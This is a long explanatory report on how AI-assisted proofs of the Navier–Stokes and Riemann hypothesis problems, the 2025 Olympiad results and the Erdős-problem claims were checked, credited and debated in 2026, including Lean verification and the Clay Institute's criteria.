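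Critics gained a better argument on 17 September, when Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) published *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. They considered flows that, like OpenAI's, have a core perfectly symmetrical about its axis and obey the same limits on how fast the vortex speeds up and shrinks. They proved that no such flow can blow up at that point if the force is zero, or if it is real analytic and stays suitably bounded. The values of a real analytic function in one small patch determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is zero outside a limited region, so if it were analytic it would have to be zero everywhere.

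OpenAI's vortex therefore needs its force, and the proof can't be extended to an unforced flow by simply removing it. Howlett went further and wrote that the method can only work with a contrived force unlike anything in the real world. The theorem doesn't establish that, because a realistic force can also be non-analytic. An engineer might well model a propeller, for example, with a force that acts only near the blades. The better reason to call OpenAI's force contrived is that it is what was left over from a flow designed to blow up.

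The force doesn't have to be strong, though. Lei and Ren started from a moment shortly before the blow-up, when the fluid was already moving, and rescaled the solution to ordinary size. Because OpenAI's force fades extremely fast near the point of blow-up, the rescaled force can be as weak as one likes. The fluid's own motion then drives nearly all of the blow-up, but the force must still have exactly the right pattern. This narrows the gap between the forced and unforced problems but doesn't close it, since an arbitrarily weak force is still not zero.

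Terence Tao, whose own work on a modified version of the equations had pointed towards blow-up, wrote about Buckmaster and Alpöge's results on the forced equations just before OpenAI's announcement. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) called solving these problems "only a proxy goal" for developing mathematical understanding. He reported that people already widely expected blow-up both with and without a force. In his view, a yes or no answer to either version is worth much less than a method that people can learn from.

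OpenAI's proof met the criterion as Fefferman wrote it, but it wasn't the result most specialists wanted. Harrison's watch raised the same problem under the Longitude Act. Fefferman could have avoided this problem by requiring the force in statements C and D to be zero, but they would have been harder to prove.

### The proof without a force

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up from a smooth start with no force, both in open space and in a repeating box. This disproves A and B. It also proves C and D again, with the force set to zero.

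OpenAI's proof had no gap, and it met the prize conditions, as Shaw (2026) acknowledges in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*. Earlier in the article, however, Shaw describes the new proof as closing a loophole in OpenAI's proof and says that the dispute is now about whether OpenAI had met those conditions. The gap was between the official question and the one that experts cared about. The new proof follows what Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls one of the expected paths, although Howlett had written in September that the loophole would never be closed without a completely new idea.

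The method is to look for a discretely self-similar flow, one that keeps repeating the same pattern at a smaller size and a higher speed, like the whirl that halves its width and doubles its speed. A computer can find a flow that almost does this, but an approximate solution is not a proof, so the method also requires proving that an exact solution lies close to it.

For example, nobody can write out the square root of 2 in full, but 1.41² − 2 is −0.0119 and 1.42² − 2 is +0.0164, so an exact root must lie between 1.41 and 1.42. For a fluid, the computer has to control the errors in a huge number of such calculations. It can do this with interval arithmetic, which stores each number as a range sure to contain the true value, so that rounding can't invalidate the result.

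*AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes what they released. The paper runs to 79 pages, and the Lean version has roughly 600,000 lines. The Lean proof assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists and derives the blow-up from it. The profile is in a separate file, which they call the certificate. As of 21 November, they had not released that file or the interval-arithmetic check, though they promised the file soon. They had published a cryptographic hash of the certificate, a kind of fingerprint that will let others confirm that the file has not changed since.

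At that point, anyone could use Lean to check that such a profile leads to a blow-up, but only the authors could check the numbers behind the profile itself. Releasing two files would let others check those too. Tao thought the proof's strategy was broadly clear but the write-up needed more work. Buckmaster explained the rough state of the paper by writing, "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting".

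On the same day, the pair and Matei Coiculescu published a companion proof that solutions of the unforced Euler equations can blow up. Tao ranked it the best digested of that day's results, with a readable paper as well as a Lean version.

### Who deserves the credit?

The "last time" was in September. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with an external force, while most other groups worked without one. They build a flow from infinitely many layers. Each new layer starts as a small, rapidly varying ripple, which the existing flow amplifies. Just before the blow-up, the new layer becomes dominant and can amplify the next one. By 2023 they had proved that a solution to a version of the Euler equations blows up this way, but with a rough force. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but adding infinitely many of these forces together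 made the total rough.

C requires a force that is smooth in both space and time. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe an earlier theorem of theirs, about fluid seeping through a porous material, that came very close, with a force that was smooth in space but only bounded in time.

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this programme and, with a lot of help from AI models, obtained a fully smooth force for three simpler equations, including Euler. They had a Lean-verified proof for Euler by 22 August and planned to spend longer making it readable, but they released everything just before midnight on 7 September because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Tao (2026) called the work "a remarkable achievement". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours after the release.

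OpenAI says that it began its effort after hearing on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Nobody disputes that the rumours came first, but there is a dispute over whether OpenAI had any information beyond them. The pair had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether the company had used their data, but that he got no answer when he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions.

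OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Outsiders have no way to settle whether it did. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

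Buckmaster also thought it suspicious that OpenAI had used a force, since almost nobody else was trying that approach. This is weak evidence, because Fefferman's description lists the forced versions, and a company that tried all four statements would have come across them anyway. OpenAI's method also differs from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. By Tao's account, the ripples in their approach barely affect the larger flow. In OpenAI's construction that effect is essential, because the momentum the ripples carry cancels the infinite part of the force. But both approaches use a large flow to amplify small ripples, and OpenAI's agents could read from a stored copy of the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers had been available for years.

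OpenAI was slow to acknowledge them. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) compared archived copies of the company's paper and reports that the original version did not cite either man. OpenAI replaced it on the evening of 8 September with a version one page longer. Fefferman told Quanta that the two were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the job, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

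The two sides also describe their conversations of 6 September differently. OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. It does recognise their priority on the forced Euler equations. Buckmaster says one proposal was that he write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge, and that he declined. Bubeck replied that it would have been inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. That is a reasonable position for a company to take on its own paper, but Buckmaster had grounds to resent being asked to drop his collaborator.

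OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 11 September, three days after the announcement. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) refers to the announcement that the problem "has apparently been settled" and calls the process for evaluating it "deliberately unhurried". The institute did not name OpenAI or the statement OpenAI had proved. "Apparently" was a sensible word, because hardly anyone could have read the whole proof by then.

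The institute may eventually have to choose between several claims. OpenAI was first to prove what Fefferman asked for, so a prize for the first proof of C would go to OpenAI, which doesn't want it. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof also answers the official question, since C permits a force of zero, and it was the first published proof of what most of the field wanted to know. The institute's rules also allow it to recognise earlier work on which a solution depends, so it could honour Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa even if OpenAI never asks for the prize.

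### Yang–Mills needs both halves

The Yang–Mills problem has a stricter criterion than the Navier–Stokes problem, for which Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements. Jaffe and Witten asked for both a mathematically sound construction of the quantum theory in four-dimensional space-time and a proof that it has a mass gap. The gap matters to physicists because it would help explain why the strong nuclear force acts only over very short distances.

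An AI system has produced a construction that, by one assessment, meets the existence part. The prize also requires a proof of the mass gap, which was still open in November 2026, so the problem remains unsolved. If Jaffe and Witten had let solvers choose between the two parts, someone might now have a claim to the $1 million without explaining the range of the nuclear force.

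## Does a proof count before people understand it?

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and other mathematicians can already build on the result. But he released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an explanatory paper. At the time, nobody could say why the hypothesis is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute has said it is waiting for human understanding, and some philosophers doubt that the code should be called a proof.

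### What the hypothesis says about primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The best simple formula for estimating the count, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to.

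The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis forward in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime p, which is why the function contains information about primes. Riemann extended it to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. Mathematicians understand well why the extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, those other zeros all have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

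Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows roughly as x to the power of the zero's real part. When x is 10^20, a zero on the line adds a wave on the scale of 10^10. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would add one on the scale of 10^18, a hundred million times larger.

Computers had found more than ten trillion zeros before November, all on the line. Number theorists had good reason to want more than numerical evidence. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes at every large value anyone has computed, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must eventually give an underestimate.

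Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

In August 2026 one of Anthropic's models raised a known lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The company did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

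Three months later Alpöge posted a four-page note and the code. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, but that Alpöge was a serious number theorist and a computer could check his work. Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

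The code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. It filled more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Alpöge said he had not posted a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages and nobody could have read it. A few days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and the real one was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He said he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway, had made no effort to keep the code short, and expected most of it to be unnecessary. The proof's length was therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the argument.

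### What the kernel checks

People and AI models write Lean proofs with the help of many other programs, any of which could have bugs. Such bugs don't matter much, because all of these programs have to produce a proof that one small program, the kernel, can check. The kernel applies a short list of logical rules. If it has already accepted that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, it will accept that 12 is even. If the second fact were instead that 12 is a multiple of 3, the kernel would reject the step, even though 12 is even, because the first fact is only about multiples of 4. It checks every step this way, back to the axioms (the statements that Lean takes as given).

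Experts usually need months to check an important proof, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but they checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked it against four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November: the formal statement must match the original conjecture, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and no other, and the proof must not exploit a fault in Lean itself.

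Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also listed the axioms on which the proof depends (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The list matters because Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so anyone could "prove" the hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. The list would also show any placeholder for a missing step. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians use routinely. One treats two statements as equal when each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same.

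The kernel could have a bug, so several people ran the proof through other kernels, written independently in different programming languages. Rubinstein used one of these to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on, and it found no errors. Two of the checkers used come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The testers first exported the proof as plain data so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the check. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT who ran his own checks, put the chance of an error at practically zero, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026).

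### A correct proof of the wrong statement

None of this would help if the formal statement meant something other than the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. This is a famous open problem on which a beginner could easily appear to succeed by writing the following in Lean:

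For every N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that p − q ≤ 2.

Suppose the twin prime conjecture is written in Lean as "for every N, there are distinct primes p and q above N with p − q at most 2." If p and q are natural numbers, this is much weaker than the conjecture, because Lean's subtraction stops at zero. For example, 101 − 107 is 0, so any two primes above N meet the condition as long as p is the smaller one. The flaw is easy to miss because p − q looks like the gap between the primes, and two large primes can't differ by only 1. The statement has a very short proof, since Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes. Every kernel would accept that proof, but it would establish nothing about twin primes.

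No program can rule out such mistakes, because it has no access to what the author meant. People have to read the statement and every definition it uses. In Alpöge's case, Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 avoids a problem much like the one with subtraction. In ordinary mathematics, the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it an artificial one.

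The communities then wrote a separate file that contained only this statement and used nothing from Alpöge's code, since he could have redefined a term there by accident or on purpose. Two programs confirmed that he had proved exactly the statement in the file.

Critics have also complained that some definitions inside the proof are vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies them, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a definition could mislead someone trying to learn from the code, but it can't undermine the result. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, and if an intermediate theorem covers no objects, the kernel rejects any later step that applies it to one.

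This makes the Riemann proof easier to trust than Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. The Lean version of that proof at first assumed a numerical profile that outsiders could not inspect. But even a perfect check doesn't explain the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

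### The four-colour theorem and Kepler's spheres

For fifty years, mathematicians had argued about proofs that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that any smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours showing that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Many mathematicians were unhappy that they could not go through the cases themselves. The theorem was not formally verified until 2005, as MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes. Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, verified it with Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

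The Kepler conjecture gave referees even more trouble. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, worked out with his student Samuel Ferguson, of about 250 pages of argument and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals, gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published it in 2005.

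Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent certainty. He wanted to convince the world that his proof was right, according to a review of a book about Lean on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). He started a project to write the whole argument in a form that a proof checker could verify, and finished it in 2014 with more than twenty collaborators.

The same review contrasts Hales with Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself. In 2020 Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems, about which he still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin led the team that verified it in Lean by 2022, with only minor corrections. According to slides by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean an assistant in finding a way through the jungle of the argument. People can therefore use a formal proof as a guide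 to an argument they don't yet follow, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from Alpöge's code.

In all three cases, though, the authors understood their strategy before anyone used a proof checker. Appel and Haken could explain why a finite list of cases was enough, even though no person could work through the list. Alpöge's readers had a verified result but no account of the strategy behind it. According to Torres, Terence Tao places this result at the far end of a range from ordinary readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean.

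### Must a proof be intelligible?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand, and that give them insight. They argue that proof is special in mathematics because it removes the need to trust others. If a trustworthy colleague tells you that a theorem is true, her testimony is a good reason to believe it, but if she gives you the proof, you can in principle go through it yourself. For most of history, they argue, people could do this only because proofs were intelligible. They accept that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that people usually defend them by saying that someone could write them out in full formal detail. They think the flood of formal proofs from AI might lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

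Their argument from testimony is weaker here than it looks. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download Alpöge's code and check it, and a sceptic who distrusts the existing kernels can write another, as several people have. They still have to trust a machine, but that requires much less trust than taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word. Ordinary mathematics also relies heavily on testimony, because no researcher can verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck".

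The demand for insight is harder to dismiss, but insight is better seen as a quality of good proofs than as part of the definition of a proof. Suppose that in 2028 somebody writes a clear 300-page version of Alpöge's argument, using the same ideas in the same order. De Toffoli and Duede's definition would imply that the ideas became a proof only in 2028, which would be odd. If they reply that the argument was intelligible all along but badly presented, then the Lean code might already qualify as a proof.

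Others objected to how Alpöge released the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the release, accuses AI companies of valuing technical validity over accountability, clarity and understanding. The statement says that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The last claim was out of date within a day, unless "full certainty" means a standard that human refereeing has never met either. The association also worries that mathematicians will come to depend on machines that a few companies control, a concern that a valid proof does not address.

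Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, argued that Lean certificates can't be trusted without extensive peer review. She also wrote that in one sense nothing had changed, since many people were already fairly sure that the hypothesis was true and didn't know how to prove it. This understates what the code added. Many published theorems begin with "assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis", and those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, running the test with every value up to 2(ln n)² is enough. For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 values. Anyone can now rely on this limit without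 understanding Alpöge's proof. The practical gain is small, since mathematicians found another fast test in 2002 that doesn't need the assumption, but the same reasoning applies to results that have no such alternative.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a critic of Mochizuki's abc proof, disagreed. Writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. He argued that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that proof and understanding are now separate. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in an endless library and takes it off the shelf so that everyone else can try to read it. He concluded, "Now the work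 on RH can begin," and later agreed with a reader that the comparison gave Alpöge too little credit.

Another of his readers pointed out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians use all the time. The proof takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. The comparison is imperfect, since each part of that proof had an author who understood it. But the classification also counts against relying on understanding alone, because specialists declared it complete in the early 1980s despite a serious gap in one large case. A kernel would have caught the gap immediately, but it remained until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

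Calegari is right that publishing the proof was better than withholding it, but Alpöge may still have owed his colleagues an explanation. After OpenAI's large release of manuscripts in October, Huiberts (2026) had argued in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and which steps are new. Calegari's defence is that Alpöge was not claiming credit in the traditional sense. This only partly answers Huiberts, because she thinks the duty comes from having the opportunity to write about the result, which at first only Alpöge and Anthropic had.

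### The 940-page rival

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's who had worked on it for 12 years. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the work was "all human, with no AI" and that Conrad had studied it closely for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the manuscript before announcing it. Conrad said that Alpöge's release had left them to choose between publishing an unfinished paper and watching an AI company take the credit first. Scientific American reported the two as duelling claims.

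Masullo's 940-page manuscript, *The Music of the Primes*, begins with André Weil's formula linking a sum over the primes to a sum over the zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes derived a version for finitely many primes at a time, which Masullo tries to extend to all primes. According to APPSO's outline, he then measures functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line can contribute to the formula. He makes the strip as narrow as he likes and concludes that there are no zeros off the line.

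Some mathematicians found Masullo's draft much more appealing than Alpöge's code. One of them, posting as theHigherGeometer (2026), preferred to read a serious, readable attempt that had been holding up under review rather than something "inscrutable" from a company. But readers soon reported problems in the draft, often with the help of AI models. Vakil said these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof, according to IANS (2026), and Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision".

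Calegari was cautious about the AI reports, because in his experience ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. He already doubted the proof because he had heard rumours around 2017 that Masullo was claiming to have settled several other famous conjectures, though he admitted this was hearsay. He also thought Vakil should not have posted the draft, since the post seemed to carry the endorsement of the society's president and helped the press present the story as a battle between humans and machines.

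A public project of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated Masullo's argument into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. In a draft of this length, many of those could be slips that Masullo can correct. More damagingly, they found that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Any proof of the hypothesis must at some point establish something that strong, but unless Masullo can justify this step independently, his manuscript assumes what it sets out to prove and only reformulates the problem.

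People could read Masullo's manuscript from the start, but they still did not know whether it was correct. Conrad, an expert who knew the author well, had studied it for months and, by Vakil's account, thought it was looking good.

### From code to an explanation

Volunteers first tried to shorten Alpöge's proof by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. This removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and the shortened version never compiled. They learned that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the original, according to Jay. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including large areas of established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

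On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, with notes and a guide for human readers. An ordinary 12-core computer can check the new version in one or two hours, whereas the original took a powerful server 21 hours. Rubinstein, this time using six kernels, confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems.

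Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same number of pages per line as the original. But this uses Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With his corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. The real number is probably higher, since shorter code tends to contain more mathematics per line.

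Rubinstein has gone furthest towards an explanation. On 22 November he posted the second draft of a 265-page guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, that covers only the original zeta function. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates. The inequality puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. In general, a zero off the line would cause unusually large swings in such sums, so a strict enough limit can rule one out. The guide includes proofs of the two estimates but not of the inequality. Rubinstein reduces the inequality to thirteen other statements, none of which he proves outright, and he refers the reader to the Lean code for some of what he needs.

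He later wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. McBurnett sees another sign of progress in the company Axiom's extension of the method to whole families of related functions. That extension still relies on three published theorems that nobody has checked in Lean as part of the work. People can evidently adapt parts of the argument before they can fully explain it.

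AI models did much of the drafting in all of this work, so mathematicians are relying on them to explain the proof as well as find it. Tao has called the models' record on explanation "decidedly mixed" because they tend to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. In a lecture that summer, he had argued that mathematics should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting it. He thought the most valuable stage is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

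### What the Clay Institute is waiting for

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It did not question the proof's correctness, but it expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be hard. It said that its rules rest on the principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Two days earlier it had publicised an interview in which its president, Martin Bridson, spoke to Brady Haran of the maths podcast Numberphile about the future of the prizes in light of AI.

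When the institute wrote its rules, specialists nearly always accepted a proof because they understood it. They accepted Perelman's after working through it. Many of them accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because several proof-checking kernels had verified it, so the institute can no longer take acceptance as a sign that anyone understands the argument. It could have decided that acceptance was enough, but it chose to insist on understanding, which fits its stated aim for the prizes.

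But "rigorous human understanding" is a vague condition, and Harrison's experience shows that one can leave a successful entrant waiting for years. The institute's position is easier to defend than Parliament's was in 1765, because it has always required general acceptance and did not add a test afterwards. It could still tell mathematicians what would meet the condition. Two teams, working separately, wrote out Perelman's whole argument in their own words and found that it held, which suggests a workable standard.

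Nobody has met that standard for the Riemann proof, and the institute's two-year waiting period starts only when a suitable journal publishes a solution. Even if such a journal published a readable version early in 2027, the institute could not award the prize under its normal procedure before 2029.

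## How were AI companies' other mathematical claims checked?

Most of the AI companies' mathematical claims concerned problems that carried no prize, so there was no committee to judge them. The companies mostly chose their own checkers. In 2025 OpenAI graded its own Olympiad answers, and one of its executives announced ten discoveries that turned out to be existing results found in a literature search. By late 2026 the company was releasing Lean code with many of its results and reporting how many problems it had tried, but it left much of the checking to volunteers.

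### Two gold medals, one of them official

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven marks, so the maximum is 42. Examiners called coordinators agree the marks with each country's team leaders, using a scheme that the organisers keep private. In July 2025, a gold medal required at least 35 marks.

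On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35, with complete solutions to five problems and no points for the sixth. Three people led the work, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark the answers and finalised each score once all three agreed. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 by solving five problems, but the official coordinators had marked its answers.

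Both scores were exactly at the gold cutoff, so losing one mark would have meant silver. Coordinators deduct marks for errors such as a forgotten case or an unproved claim, and OpenAI's markers did not have the marking scheme that sets those deductions. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, argued that nobody could claim a medal without it. The scheme matters less than he suggested, because a complete proof earns seven marks under any scheme. OpenAI published its five proofs, and mathematicians who read them generally thought they were correct, so its score was probably right, although it had no authority to award itself a medal.

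Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 marks and said the graders had found its solutions clear and precise. But the organisers said they could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The official marks showed that Google DeepMind's proofs were correct, but not that its model had worked under the same conditions as the students, who work in a supervised hall with a time limit.

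The organisers had also asked companies to wait about a week after the closing ceremony before announcing their scores, so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI announced its score on the day of the ceremony, and said the organiser it had spoken to had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over.

### What "open" means on a list

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that labels each one open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

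Bloom replied that this was a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted the post.

Someone can easily solve a problem without the keeper of the list finding out. They may not know that Erdős asked the question, may describe it in different terms, or may prove the answer while working on something else. Even a search that finds no solution can't show that nobody has solved the problem. The label "open" is therefore much weaker evidence for an obscure question on a volunteer's website than for the Hodge conjecture, whose solution thousands of mathematicians would have noticed.

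OpenAI's researchers first described the work accurately, as finding solutions to problems that the website listed as open. Weil introduced the mistake by writing "previously unsolved" instead, much as reports about AlphaFold dropped the words "for single proteins". The search was still useful, because it allowed Bloom to correct ten entries.

AI models soon produced proofs of their own. By January 2026 several problems had moved from open to solved with some credit to AI, according to the news site Storyboard18, though in some cases the models had again helped by finding earlier work. Even a new proof doesn't show that a problem was still open. GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281 that month, and a contributor to Bloom's website then found that the result followed from two old theorems. A proof checker can't catch this, because it has no information about earlier proofs. According to the timeline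 on Lean's website, Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its system AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine Erdős problems autonomously. Someone had to search the literature as well as check the proofs before these nine problems could be called newly solved.

### Problems with hidden answers

A test called First Proof avoided this difficulty in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians, including a Fields Medallist, set ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). They had already solved the problems and kept their solutions encrypted for about a week. As in CASP, the answers existed but entrants could not look them up.

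OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), where it wrote that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For example, it first thought that six of its proofs were probably right, then accepted that one of them was wrong after the organisers and other mathematicians had commented. Because other people had chosen the problems, OpenAI could not improve its result by leaving out the failures. However, "impossible" is a poor description of the problems, because the people who contributed them had already solved them.

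### How long did the checking take?

The three best-known results of 2026 outside the Millennium problems needed very different amounts of checking.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance. If you shrink the grid so that five steps make one unit, each point far enough from the edge has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanted directions to the four straight ones. Erdős conjectured that, however the points are arranged, the number of pairs would eventually stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01 or n^1.001. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed power above 1, there are arrangements of more and more points that always have more pairs than n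 raised to that power.

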